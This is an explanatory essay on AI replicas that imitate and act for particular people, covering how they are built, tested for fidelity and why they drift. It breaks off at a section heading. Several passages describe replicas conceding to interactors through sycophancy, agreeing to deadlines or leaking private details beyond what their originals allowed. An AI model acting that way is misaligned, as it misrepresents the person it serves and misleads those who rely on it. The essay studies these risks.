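# Digital replicas that act for a person: effects on the person's agency, self-presentation and identity

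## What a digital replica is, how one is built and who is involved

A digital replica is an AI system that imitates one particular person. Its builder supplies that person's messages, writing or recordings, and the system answers other people roughly as the person would. Large language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, have made replicas cheap and quick to build, and living people now use them to draft letters, help teach courses and give advice while they do something else. Because a replica carries a real person's name, people who deal with it may judge that person by its answers, or expect the person to keep a promise the replica made.

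Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital currency company Circle, has such a system, which Sarah Kessler describes in The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). It began as a writing assistant. Using the AI model Claude, Allaire fed an agent his podcast interviews, public writing and internal company communications, and called the result the "Jeremy Allaire skill". He was so impressed by how well it captured his thinking that he opened it to Circle's more than 1,000 employees, who can now try out ideas on it before bringing them to him. He said it is there for anyone "who wants to have a dialogue with me". The employees are talking to software, and Allaire may never learn what they said, so his wording shows how easily people can confuse talking to a replica with talking to the person.

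### What counts as a replica

Writers have not agreed on a name for digital replicas. They use "clone", "digital duplicate", "digital twin" and "AI SIM", short for AI Simulation of an Individual Mind. In *From AI SIM to AI Twinning*, Jurčys, Fenwick and Minssen (2026) prefer a spectrum that runs from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication.

The most useful definition comes from *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022), which predates ChatGPT and was written with chess engines in mind that play like a particular human player. It identifies three features. The model targets a specific individual, whereas most AI imitates people in general. It is generative, meaning it produces new behaviour in situations the individual never met. It is also interactive, so its output depends on what somebody else has just done. A replica of Allaire can therefore answer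 new emails as they arrive, unlike a single text written in Allaire's style.

A digital replica is always partial. It might copy only a person's prose style and their opinions on product strategy. It is also at least semi-autonomous, because it composes its answers without the person directing each one.

These conditions separate replicas from several things that resemble them. A deepfake shows a real person doing something they never did, but it is a fixed recording and cannot answer questions. The same is true of a harmless video avatar, like the one a colleague made of a sales chief at the storage company Wasabi, on horseback in a cowboy costume. A recommender system builds a profile of one user, but only to predict what that user will watch or buy; it doesn't interact with anyone on the user's behalf. A game avatar represents the player, but the player controls it, and it need not resemble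 them. Coll, Lauer-Schmaltz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards the "Digital Me"* that "digital twin" was originally an engineering term for a model of a machine that is kept up to date with sensor data, so that engineers can predict when the machine will need maintenance. Digital twins of people usually model their bodies and health.

Digital replicas are most similar to generic assistants. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, distinguish "personalized" agents, which are tools adapted to a user, from "personal" agents, which reproduce the user's own voice and reasoning. An assistant that has learned that Allaire dislikes early meetings will decline one on his behalf, whereas a replica will reply as if it were Allaire declining.

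McIlroy-Young and colleagues admit that these are differences of degree. For example, a companion chatbot that remembers its user for years builds up a model of that user's beliefs and habits. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) would therefore classify systems by what they do rather than by the vendor's label.

### Four roles

Every replica involves four roles, though not always four people. The *original* is the real person it resembles, called the "target" in much of the literature. The *builder* makes the replica. The *operator* deploys it and decides what it may do. The *interactor* talks to it or deals with it in some other way.

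Allaire is the original, the builder and the operator. If the skill misstates his views, he can change its material or switch it off. The remaining difficulties are mostly for his employees, who may not know which messages he wrote or how far they can rely on an answer he has not seen. McIlroy-Young and colleagues raise a subtler problem, in which someone runs a replica of themselves and sets it to be more polite than they are without telling anyone. They ask whether this is a deception, and whether it is a worse one than taking advice on how to write politely.

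The start-up Sensay plans to let companies keep AI versions of departing employees as a kind of consultant, The Straits Times reports. Sensay is the builder, the old employer is the operator, and the interactors are former colleagues. The original, who has left the company, may never see the conversations, so a mistake could damage their reputation without their knowledge, and somebody else would have to correct it. Permission and payment, which hardly arise for Allaire, become pressing, as does accuracy. Even an accurate replica may harm the original's reputation. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine an online class that runs a replica of each teaching assistant, and ask whether a faithful but rude replica should lower the students' opinion of the real assistant.

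The original and the interactor can also be the same person. In *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), a study of chatbots for mental health support, the prompt tells the model to act as the user's own clone "from the future".

### How a builder makes one

Wellyanto and colleagues built a replica of the study's lead author to see whether his friends could tell the two apart in a live chat. They documented their method in unusual detail.

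The lead author first exported 434,085 messages, dating from 2013 to 2024, from six platforms that included Facebook Messenger, iMessage, WhatsApp and Tinder. Privacy law requires platforms to give users their own records, so anyone can gather such an archive. The team then removed links, media and sensitive conversations and replaced names with codes. The lead author had sent only 38.9% of the messages himself; other people sent the rest. Nearly two thirds came from Messenger, so the archive mostly shows how he writes in one social setting. He also took a 120-question personality test, described his own writing habits and spent an hour writing a 2,400-word autobiography.

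The simplest way to use such material is to put some of it in the *prompt*, the text that a language model reads before it replies. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) gave several models a hand-picked chat excerpt of 15 to 38 messages, along with facts about the person. One model picked up abbreviations and emoji, but the replies were generally too polished and enthusiastic, and acquaintances noticed. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may well imitate a person's style better. Better imitation would not fix another weakness, which is that a prompt contains nothing that happened after somebody wrote it. Coll and colleagues gave a model a description of a fictional man called Martin, and when a "friend" asked about his recent projects, the model made some up.

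*Retrieval* gives the model access to a whole archive, a little at a time. Wellyanto and colleagues cut the messages into chunks of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and indexed each chunk by its meaning. Whenever a new message arrived, the system found the 50 chunks closest in meaning to the current conversation and pasted them into the prompt. These old messages took up about 25,000 of the prompt's 31,000 tokens, compared with 3,300 for the autobiography and 400 for the personality scores. Retrieval is good at substance, meaning what the person likes, did or thinks. According to Shi and colleagues, it typically fails by returning passages that are out of date or make little sense out of context.

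*Fine-tuning* changes the model itself. The builder turns the message history into a large set of examples, each pairing a conversation up to some point with the reply the person sent. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its replies resemble the person's. Shi and colleagues did this for under $5 of computing, and a small model trained on 500 examples and given a memory system did about as well as their best prompted model. Fine-tuning captures manner, such as brevity, slang and the rhythm of short messages, but it also produces abrupt changes of subject. Shi and colleagues suspect this happens because people often write about something going on outside the chat, and a model trained only on the messages learns the changes of subject without the events that prompted them.

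*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on another volunteer's ten years of messages. One example shows the trade-off. When asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned model gave a short, natural reply that named no film, while the model with retrieval mentioned *The Lord of the Rings* in generic phrasing. A model using both methods answered "Mostly sci-fi, like Interstellar" and asked a question back. Combinations did best overall, although the volunteer's friends still preferred the genuine answers.

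The remaining method is *stored memory*, which keeps growing after the replica goes into use. Coll and colleagues' system logs new conversations, summarises them and scores each memory for recency, importance and relevance to the question at hand. Their recency score simplifies to

R = 0.4 × 0.9^c + 0.6 × 0.6^a

where c is the time since the system formed the memory and a the time since it last used it. A memory that is five time steps old and has lain unused throughout scores 0.28. If the system used it one step ago, it scores 0.60. Recall thus keeps a memory alive, roughly as it does in people, though the authors arrived at the numbers by trial and error. The 25 highest-scoring memories go into the prompt with ten facts from a personal profile, and the model drafts a reply. A second pass then rewrites the draft to match how the original usually talks to this particular contact, using up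 to 50 of their earlier dialogues. Few people write to their mother as they write to their manager, and a replica that averages over both will sound slightly wrong to each.

Memory systems handle changes in a person less well. The *CloneMem* (2026) benchmark uses diaries, social media posts, messages and emails to test whether a system can follow a person's experiences, moods and changing opinions over time, and existing systems did not do this well.

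### How much the original hands over

The same replica can do very different amounts of its original's talking. Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Clones*, showed 32 social media users eight imagined uses, ranging from light editing to approaching strangers. Together with the cases already described, these suggest a ladder with four rungs:

1. **The replica suggests a draft.** The original rewrites it, or doesn't, and sends it. Allaire's skill began here. So would Liu and colleagues' "mood modifier", which makes a reply more polite or professional.
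2. **The replica sends after approval.** It prepares the finished message and the original only has to say yes.
3. **The replica sends alone.** It answers whoever writes to it. Allaire's skill now does this, as does Lennybot, the replica of the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky, which has about 100 conversations a day. Stoller (2026), in *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin*, raises the prospect of replicas in first-round job interviews.
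4. **The replica starts conversations and makes commitments.** One of Liu and colleagues' concepts introduces itself to new contacts in order to enlarge the original's network. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine a designer called Maya whose replica attends meetings for her and agrees to deadlines that she would have questioned.

The main change comes between the second and third rungs. Up to the second, the original can at least read every word before anyone else does, but from the third up, they find out afterwards or not at all. The top rung combines two powers, acting unprompted and binding the original. Bonagiri and colleagues treat these separately, as autonomy and authority, and a replica can have either without the other.

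Moving up the ladder takes little effort. Allaire, for example, went from the first rung to the third by giving his staff access to a tool he already had.

### Self-presentation and the layers of identity

Two older ideas help to explain why it matters who speaks. One comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman's *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), which analyses ordinary encounters as if they were theatre. Goffman argues that a person in front of others "guides and controls the impression they form of him". The person does this partly through expressions *given*, which are chiefly words, and partly through expressions *given off*, such as tone, timing, posture and anything else that others read as unintended. Audiences use the second kind to check the first. Goffman's example is a woman in the Shetland Islands who checked a visitor's compliments on the local dishes she served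 against how fast he lifted his fork.

People who present themselves as a certain kind of person claim the treatment due to that kind of person, and others then expect them to be one. When something threatens this impression, they try to protect it, and considerate people help by being tactful.

A replica disrupts this in two ways. First, its builders can control cues that Goffman's audiences trusted because they were hard to control. Text carries some of these expressions given off, though fewer than a face does. Players in Wellyanto and colleagues' study said that they recognised friends by punctuation, capital letters and word choice. The replica in that study waited at least ten seconds before each answer and then "typed" at 40 words a minute, a pace its builders had chosen to look human. Second, the original isn't there. Goffman's performer can see that a remark has gone down badly and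 repair the damage at once, but the original of a replica on the third rung can't see how people react.

An archive also does not record a person's *intended identity*, which is how they want a given audience to understand them now, because it contains what they wrote to other audiences, some of it years ago.

The other idea is the communication theory of identity, which treats identity as something people form and express in communication. Wehrman and Abendschein (2022) list its four layers in *Communication Theory of Identity*. The *personal* layer is how people see themselves, the *enacted* layer is how they express identity when they interact, the *relational* layer is their roles towards others, and the *communal* layer is the groups they belong to. A contradiction between layers is called an *identity gap*.

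Liu and colleagues place a replica in the enacted layer, as an extension of what the original does in front of others. In an example from Bonagiri and colleagues, Maya's replica softens objections that she would have stated directly. If she thinks of herself as blunt (the personal layer) and her team relies on her, as its lead, to say when a plan is bad (the relational layer), then each mild message sent under her name widens a gap between those layers and the enacted one. According to the theory, people try to close such gaps by changing what they do or how they think. Maya could restrict the replica, or she could start to write more like it.

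## How closely a replica matches the person, and why it drifts

When Maya's replica softens an objection she would have stated bluntly, it has clearly got something wrong, but it is harder to say exactly what it should have matched. *Fidelity* is how closely a replica's responses match what the original person would have said or done in the same situation. In practice, people judge it by comparing replicas with three different things, and a replica can do well on one comparison and badly on another.

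### Three standards

A replica can be compared with the person's *past record*, *present views* or *intended identity*. The past record is the easiest to use. A builder can hold back some old messages and check whether the replica produces the replies the person really sent. Testing against present views means comparing the replica's answers with those the person gives to the same questions today. Intended identity is the impression the person now wants to make on a given audience.

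Suppose an engineering manager called Ruth spent eight years answering weak designs from junior colleagues with messages like "No. Read the spec." Last spring one of them resigned over it. Since then Ruth has made a point of explaining her objections and finding something to praise. Her replica still answers weak designs the old way because it draws on her messages from those eight years.

The reply matches her past record almost perfectly, and it agrees with her present view that the design is weak. But it gives exactly the impression she has spent months trying to undo, because the replica copies her archive so well. A less accurate replica that fell back on the underlying language model's bland, polite style would have served her better.

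Intended identity may not always be the right standard. Ruth's colleagues may have good reason to want to know what she is really like, and a replica that showed only her best intentions would mislead them. But the tests described below all use the past record or present views, so even an excellent result on one of them would not address Ruth's problem.

### Dennett and the thousand interviews

In an early test in 2022, a group of philosophers fine-tuned GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, on the works of the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett, with his permission. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and the model, collected four machine answers to each question without picking the best ones, and asked people to find Dennett's answer among the five. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on his work were right 51% of the time, and on two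 of the ten questions they chose one of the machine's answers more often than his. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Ordinary research participants, who had little to check the answers against, did hardly better than chance.

Dennett had published for half a century on the topics he was asked about. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built replicas of people who had no published works. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and their views on society. The researchers then gave a language model each transcript and instructed it to answer as that person. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart.

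The second sitting was included because people do not always answer the same question the same way. They misread questions, waver and change their minds. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that this inconsistency limits how closely any replica can match a person, however good the model.

The 2024 version of the study became known for its 85% figure. This is the model's accuracy divided by the participants' agreement with their own earlier answers, not the share of answers the model got right. The ratio can make a model seem more accurate than it is. In a revised version of the study from November 2026, participants repeated 79.5% of their answers. Someone who knew nothing about the participants and gave the most common answer to every question would have been right 59.3% of the time, which is 75% on the same ratio.

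### The Columbia study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Advances*, reported a much less encouraging result. The researchers invited back people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background, and 1,784 of them took part in 19 new studies. These studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how willing a person was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. A replica of each person, with all their earlier answers in its prompt, answered the same new questions.

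The team scored the replicas in two ways. *Accuracy* is one minus the average gap between the person's answer and the replica's, with the gap measured as a fraction of the scale's length. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the replica answers 6, the gap is one of six possible steps, so accuracy is 0.833. *Correlation* measures whether, across the whole group, people who gave higher answers also had replicas that gave higher answers. A value of 1 means a perfect relation, 0 means no relation, and negative values mean the order is reversed.

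| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers score 0.629, because a random point on a scale is seldom at the opposite end from the true answer. A model given no information about the person closed 28% of the gap between that score and a perfect one, and a replica given the full data closed 32%. The difference between using the full data and using only demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance.

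The personal data improves correlation more clearly than accuracy, and Peng and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Two people of similar background rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. With demographic facts only, the model predicts 3 for both. With the full data, it predicts 3 and 5. Both sets of predictions are off by one point per person, so accuracy is the same, but only the second set shows which person feels less in control. On the real question behind this example, the full data raised correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

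Correlation is enough for a market researcher who wants to know which customers are most likely to buy something, but a replica that speaks for one person is better judged by accuracy. Ruth's replica could rank her correctly among 1,784 strangers and still overstate her agreement every time she disagrees with someone. Having 500 answers made almost no difference to accuracy.

Part of the mismatch comes from the data. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model for each outcome, using the same personal information plus up to 650 other people's answers to the question being predicted. Its correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of what people answered seems to have been unpredictable from the 500 questions with any method the team tried. They also tried other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness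 turned off.

An earlier evaluation of the same dataset was much more favorable. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reported that its replicas reached 87% of the test-retest benchmark, the same kind of ratio that made Park and colleagues' 85% look strong. That evaluation relied on well-known experiments, which may have been in the models' training data.

### What newer tests add

In their 2026 revision, Park and colleagues reran their simulations on a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. With demographic facts alone, the model matched 60.4% of people's survey answers, barely more than the most common answer to each question would have. With the interview it matched 69.4%, and with the interview and other survey answers together, 72.8%. They also repeated one of the Columbia team's checks, testing whether a replica is more like its original or more like the bare model. With demographics only, the simulation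 agreed with the bare model 75% of the time and with the person 61%. With the full data, it agreed with the bare model 64% of the time and with the person 73%.

So rich data helped here but hardly helped at Columbia. The newer model may be part of the reason, but a likelier one is that the test questions were closer to the data. Park and colleagues asked about religion, politics and family after an interview that had covered people's lives and social views. They removed questions that overlapped with the interview, yet the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. The Columbia questions, about topics like hiring algorithms and online targeting, were often far from anything in the replicas' data. A replica that has to answer whatever people write to it will get some questions close to its data and others far from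 it.

Opinions are also easier to copy than behavior. Park and colleagues' participants played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with all the personal data. Guessing the group's average would have given an error of 0.28, and the participants' own second attempt gave 0.21. This may not be a serious failing in a replica that only tells colleagues what the person thinks about a draft, but if a replica agrees to deadlines or divides up a budget, its job resembles the games more than the survey.

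Neither study tests whether a replica sounds like the person, because multiple-choice answers don't show a person's style. Wellyanto and colleagues tested this with a game in which a judge chats for up to ten minutes with two people under aliases, a friend of the judge and an impersonator of that friend. They discuss a topic such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbid personal questions that would immediately reveal who the friend is. In 30 rounds with only human players, judges picked the real friend 17 times, a result consistent with guessing.

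When a replica of the lead author then played, judges preferred it to a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, but preferred the real man to the replica in 13 of 20. The authors acknowledge that, with so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. The judges' failure to pick out the replica is also weak evidence that it matched him, because people struggled to recognise their own friends in this game.

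Guo and colleagues used a ranking task with more judgements and found that the result depended on who was judging. The volunteer's seven friends, who had known him for at least three years, preferred his genuine replies. Five strangers with only a basic profile of him significantly preferred the replies of one of the machine systems. That system had a memory of his messages but no fine-tuning, so it wrote in the model's ordinary manner. The strangers apparently found its generic, pleasant replies more like him than his own.

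*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports that, in Shi and colleagues' experiment, an impersonation was more likely to fail when the two people texted each other often. Texting frequency was one of the two best predictors of failure, along with how much the judge had used AI before.

Style is hardest to copy where people write most casually. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) had models imitate particular authors, then ran software that guesses who wrote a text. When GPT-4o was given five samples of an author's writing, the right author was among the software's top five guesses for 87% of imitated news reports, 60% of work emails, 39% of blogs and 27% of Reddit posts. The news figure was 84% even without samples. Reporters tend to keep to a beat, so the software was probably identifying them by topic rather than style. The models are now old, but a replica of an ordinary person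 has to work mainly from private messages, which are more like Reddit posts than news reports.

### Why replicas drift

*Drift* is a growing gap between what a replica does and the present or intended identity of the person it copies. Some causes are present from the first day, while others arise only over time or when the replica has an audience.

The most general cause of drift is the base model's default behavior. Companies train language models to be helpful, agreeable and well informed, and personal data only partly overrides this training. On a scale from 0 to 1, Peng and colleagues found that their replicas' answers were 0.252 away from those of the people they represented, but only 0.175 away from those of the same model with no personal data. The replicas' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The replicas expressed more trust in other people and more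 comfort with technology than the people they represented, and matched them worst where one answer was more socially respectable than the others.

The same habits are visible in how models write. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compared 998 messages that real users had sent to chatbots with a model's reconstructions of them. Another model scored both from 1 to 5 for how much they resembled a user's writing, based on brevity, informality and how much information came at once. The real messages averaged 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94. The reconstructions were not imitations of particular individuals, and a model did the scoring, but the result agrees with acquaintances' observations that replicas tend to be too polished and too eager. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that a replica may also drift the other way, exaggerating a bad tendency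 that the person really has, such as a bias, and repeating it at scale.

Gaps in the data cause a different kind of error, because a model generally answers even when it has no relevant information. Coll and colleagues' replica of the fictional Martin made up recent projects for him. A replica can also misrepresent a person by giving correct answers that the person couldn't give. In the Columbia studies, the replicas tended to show perfect knowledge on questions where the people themselves made mistakes. If a client asks Ruth's replica about a tax rule that Ruth has never heard of, a correct and confident answer still misrepresents her, and the client may come to rely on expertise she doesn't have.

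A model that lacks detail about a person can also answer like a typical member of that person's demographic group. The Columbia replicas' answers were only 0.132 away from answers based on demographic facts alone, so the personal questions had changed them little. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release about the study, gives the example of a replica that answers as an average woman instead of as the individual woman it represents. Replicas were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Richer data can overcome this reliance on demographics, at least on familiar topics. With interviews and surveys combined, Park and colleagues' simulations agreed with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with the demographic prediction.

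Data can be accurate and personal but still come from the wrong setting. Bonagiri and colleagues note that Maya's replica might infer her values from emails she wrote to her superiors under time pressure. It might conclude that she is deferential in general, when the emails only show that she defers to her boss. They describe a similar mistake in which a system interprets slow replies as a lack of conscientiousness, when the person was looking after a relative. Archives also represent settings unevenly. In Wellyanto and colleagues' archive, Tinder supplied 27% of the conversations but only 1% of the messages. Retrieval selects messages by meaning, regardless of whether the man was writing to a colleague or a date.

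Old data can also make a replica less like the person. Guo and colleagues gave their best replica increasing amounts of the volunteer's messages, from one year's worth to ten. Its replies shared more words and phrases with his real ones up to about eight years of messages, after which the overlap stopped growing and fell slightly. This measure can miss outdated content, since a replica that stated Ruth's old opinions in her current vocabulary would score almost as well. The poor results on *CloneMem*, which tests directly for changes in a person, suggest that stale data is a larger problem than the slight drop indicates.

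Interactors can also make a replica drift. Suppose one of Ruth's colleagues argues with her replica until it accepts a later deadline. Language models are prone to *sycophancy*, or agreeing with whoever is talking to them, and a replica with stored memory will keep the concession. On recency, Coll and colleagues' formula would then rank the concession above something Ruth really said a while ago that nobody has asked about since. The formula also counts importance and relevance, so the concession will not always rank higher overall. But it has no term for whether a memory came from Ruth or from someone who wanted something from her. This follows from the formula's design, and Coll and colleagues did not measure it.

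### Learning from its own output

The last cause can make the others worse. A replica that answers email leaves its replies in the person's sent folder, alongside those the person wrote. If the builder later updates the replica from that folder, it learns partly from its own replies. Bonagiri and colleagues describe this loop for Maya. A system that predicts she prefers conciliatory language rewrites her replies accordingly, and the rewritten replies then become evidence about how she writes.

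A small calculation shows how far this could go. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has measured these values in a real replica. Score a trait such as warmth from 0 to 10. The person is at p = 3 and the model's default is m = 8. Each time the builder trains the replica, it lands at a mixture of its training data and the default, with a pull towards the default of b = 0.2. A share s of each new training set is the replica's own earlier output, and the rest comes from the person. If the replica now stands at r, the next version will stand at

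r(next) = (1 − b) × [(1 − s) × p + s × r] + b × m

With s = 0, the replica learns only from the person, and its warmth is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.0. It is one point warmer than the person, and remains so no matter how often the builder retrains it.

Now let half of each new training set be the replica's own output. The first version, from the person's messages alone, is at 4.0. The next training set averages 3.5, halfway between 3 and 4, and the next version lands at 0.8 × 3.5 + 1.6 = 4.4. The one after that lands at 4.56. The steps shrink each time, and the replica settles where the next version equals the current one:

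r = [(1 − b)(1 − s)p + bm] / [1 − (1 − b)s]

For s = 0.5 this gives 4.7, and for s = 0.9 it gives 6.6. At s = 0.9 the replica is closer to the model's default than to the person, although each round of training pulls it only a fifth of the way toward that default.

A share s of 0.9 is plausible, since a replica might answer nine messages for every one the person writes, and the builder might train on the whole folder. The more the replica writes, the less the folder reflects the person. In principle, a builder can easily bring s back to zero by labeling the replica's messages and leaving them out of training. Messages that the person has properly rewritten can stay in, but those they approved with a glance probably should not.

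So far the person has stayed at 3, which stops the replica from drifting all the way to 8. Suppose the person also moves a little towards the replica in every round, as some of Liu and colleagues' interviewees expected to do to avoid seeming inconsistent. The scores then stop changing only when the person and the replica have the same score, x. Putting x in place of both p and r gives x = (1 − b)x + bm, and the only solution is x = m, so both end at 8. The size of the pull and the speed at which the person copies the replica affect only how long this takes. The calculation leaves out the friends, moods and history that pull real people back, so 8 is the value the model settles at and not a forecast. It does show that checking a replica against its original would miss this kind of drift, since by the end their scores would be the same.

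### Whether accuracy makes errors more costly

McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that the risk these errors pose to a person's reputation could grow as replicas improve. People who deal with a crude replica see a caricature and blame its blunders on the software. People trust an accurate replica more, partly because they can compare some of its answers with what the person really said and find that they match. If it then produces something offensive or foolish, they take that as a sign of what the person is like. Even words from an openly fictional work can be attributed to the real person it portrays. Obituaries of Mark Felt, the anonymous source in the Watergate scandal, credited him with the advice "Follow the money", which a screenwriter had invented for his character in a film.

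A more accurate replica makes fewer errors, but people are more likely to believe each one, meaning that they attribute it to the original person. The number of believed errors is the number of errors multiplied by the chance that people believe each one. In an invented example, a crude replica gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and people believe a tenth of those errors, which makes two believed errors. A better replica gets 8 wrong and people believe half, which makes four. An excellent one gets 1 wrong and people believe it nine times in ten, which makes 0.9.

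Damage therefore rises as long as belief grows by a larger factor than errors shrink. This cannot continue indefinitely, because belief cannot exceed 100% while errors can keep falling. So the reply is right about excellent replicas, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues may be right about the mediocre and fairly good ones that come before them. However, people use good replicas more. If the excellent replica handles ten times as many conversations as the better one did, it produces nine believed errors where the better one produced four.

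Where today's replicas fall on this curve depends on what makes people believe them, and here the evidence favours McIlroy-Young and colleagues. Players in Wellyanto and colleagues' game relied on traits like sociability as well as on word choice and punctuation, and rarely mentioned values or preferences. The rules discouraged personal questions, which must have had some effect. But if people do judge mainly by manner, a builder can make a replica more convincing by improving its style without correcting its mistaken opinions. People's confidence is also a poor safeguard, since judges who picked the wrong person in the all-human rounds were still, on average, 72% sure of their choice. The remaining errors are also easy to believe, because a replica that is slightly too agreeable, sensible and well informed doesn't sound broken.

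*From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) argues that people who interact with a replica cannot learn to spot such errors, even with practice. When a colleague doubts something a replica has said, the replica may have a faulty picture of the person, the colleague may not know the person's real view, or the language model may have malfunctioned. The colleague cannot tell which of these has happened. People learn where an ordinary AI tool fails because they eventually see the right answer, but here the right answer is what the person actually thinks, which the colleague cannot observe.

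Their argument comes from design discussions rather than an experiment, and it seems too strong as stated, because colleagues can usually ask the person. It holds where asking is awkward or impossible, as it would be for a customer, a stranger online or a junior employee who does not want to question what the boss seems to have said. These people also know the original least well, and the strangers in Guo and colleagues' study preferred the machine's version of the man to his own.

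Andersson and Elmqvist suggest that a replica should show which document an answer is based on, so that a colleague can tell what Ruth wrote in a project brief from what the system has inferred about her. This would give people a reason to believe the inferences less, though it would not make the replica more accurate.

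## Who controls the impression others form

When Ruth's replica sends a blunt reply to a junior colleague, the colleague's opinion of Ruth changes, and Ruth isn't there to influence it as she could in person. Goffman's account of self-presentation implies that this influence depends on three abilities, although he does not list them this way. Ruth must be able to choose what to show and what to hold back, and to adapt what she shows to the person in front of her, since a remark that amuses an old friend can alarm a client. When something goes wrong, she must also be able to repair the impression by explaining, apologising or making a joke before it becomes fixed.

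Goffman's theory became a foundation for research on how people present themselves online, according to *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers. That research began with early online communities, where a site's design limited what people could show of themselves. People still presented themselves on those sites, whereas a replica does some of this for them.

### What social media users expected

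Liu and colleagues interviewed 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn, aged 19 to 34, about what they expected of digital replicas that act for people on social media. In the first of three rounds, 14 participants imagined being the person replicated and considered eight possible uses. The replica could adjust the tone of their replies, approach new contacts, answer visitors to their profile, adapt a post for each platform, like and comment on friends' posts, turn down invitations, write about trending topics or hold discussions with other people's replicas.

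Six of the 14 participants then each recruited three friends and handed over 100 of their own messages. The team used these messages to prompt GPT-4 to act as each participant. The 18 friends looked at mock-ups of six of the uses and talked to their friend's chatbot for five minutes, knowing it was a chatbot. The six participants then returned to read what their chatbots had said, bringing the total to 38 interviews.

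Only the five-minute chats involved a working replica. Nearly everything else in the study consists of participants' predictions of how they would feel or behave, and nobody spent long enough with a replica to show how it affects a friendship. The chatbots were also built quickly in early 2024. Interviews like these show what people care about but give little evidence of how often a problem would occur.

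People cared about different things depending on whether they imagined having a replica or hearing from a friend's. Ten of the 14 originals, the people a replica would act for, liked the idea of having it keep up with friends or make contacts for them. One wanted to support friends without "scrolling on social media constantly". But six of the 18 friends said they would be displeased to receive messages or comments from a replica, and one said it could affect whether they wanted the relationship to continue. A comment on a holiday photo is valuable mainly because a friend took the time to look at the photo, and a friend whose replica wrote the comment may not know about the holiday.

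The same thing happens at work. *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which people found AI-assisted emails polished but thought managers who relied heavily on AI were less sincere, caring and competent. Leaders seem to anticipate this reaction. Four studies in *Delegating (or not) to machines* (Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues) found that leaders were reluctant to let AI talk to their staff because they felt they had to show care. These reactions are not specific to replicas. A replica that copied a manager's style well might hide the lack of effort for longer, but employees who found out would have the same complaint.

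### Choosing what to show

In Liu and colleagues' study, several friends found the chatbot a convenient way to learn about somebody, a bit like a personal encyclopedia that answers at once. One original worried about encouraging "stalker tendencies", and another that a manipulator could use the replica to work out how its original thinks. Most participants did not raise such concerns, because they assumed they would control what information the replica could reach.

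A replica needs information to be useful, but the same fact may be appropriate to share with one person and not with another. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that books a medical appointment. It may have to pass on the patient's medical history, but it should not disclose their finances. Privacy scholars use the term *contextual integrity* for the principle that information should move only in ways that fit the setting in which somebody shared it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of the research, reports that AI agents frequently share data that is accurate and available but inappropriate for the recipient. In 2025, a start-up's agent accidentally disclosed confidential details of a possible company acquisition.

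Training can make agents less likely to reveal private information inappropriately. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate settings 39% of the time, and a 2026 training method that substantially reduced such disclosure without making the trained model worse at its tasks. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents become more likely to disclose sensitive facts when the agents around them are doing so, which matters for replicas that talk to one another.

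An interactor can also learn personal details about someone by repeatedly questioning their replica. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a job candidate who rehearses with a replica of the interviewer and learns that she likes baseball, owns two dogs and went through a difficult divorce. To learn these things in an ordinary conversation, the candidate would have to reveal something of himself, and the interviewer would notice if he pried. With a replica, he can start again as often as he likes, and the interviewer learns nothing about him. Each answer may be harmless on its own, so the problem is hard to catch with a rule that checks one message at a time.

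A replica does strengthen Ruth's control over the impression others form in one respect. She might let something slip in a tense meeting, but she can decide in advance that her replica should never discuss her health or her colleagues' pay, and software can hold back any answer that mentions either subject. This works for subjects she can name beforehand, but much less well for facts that become sensitive only when a particular person hears them.

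### Fitting it to the audience

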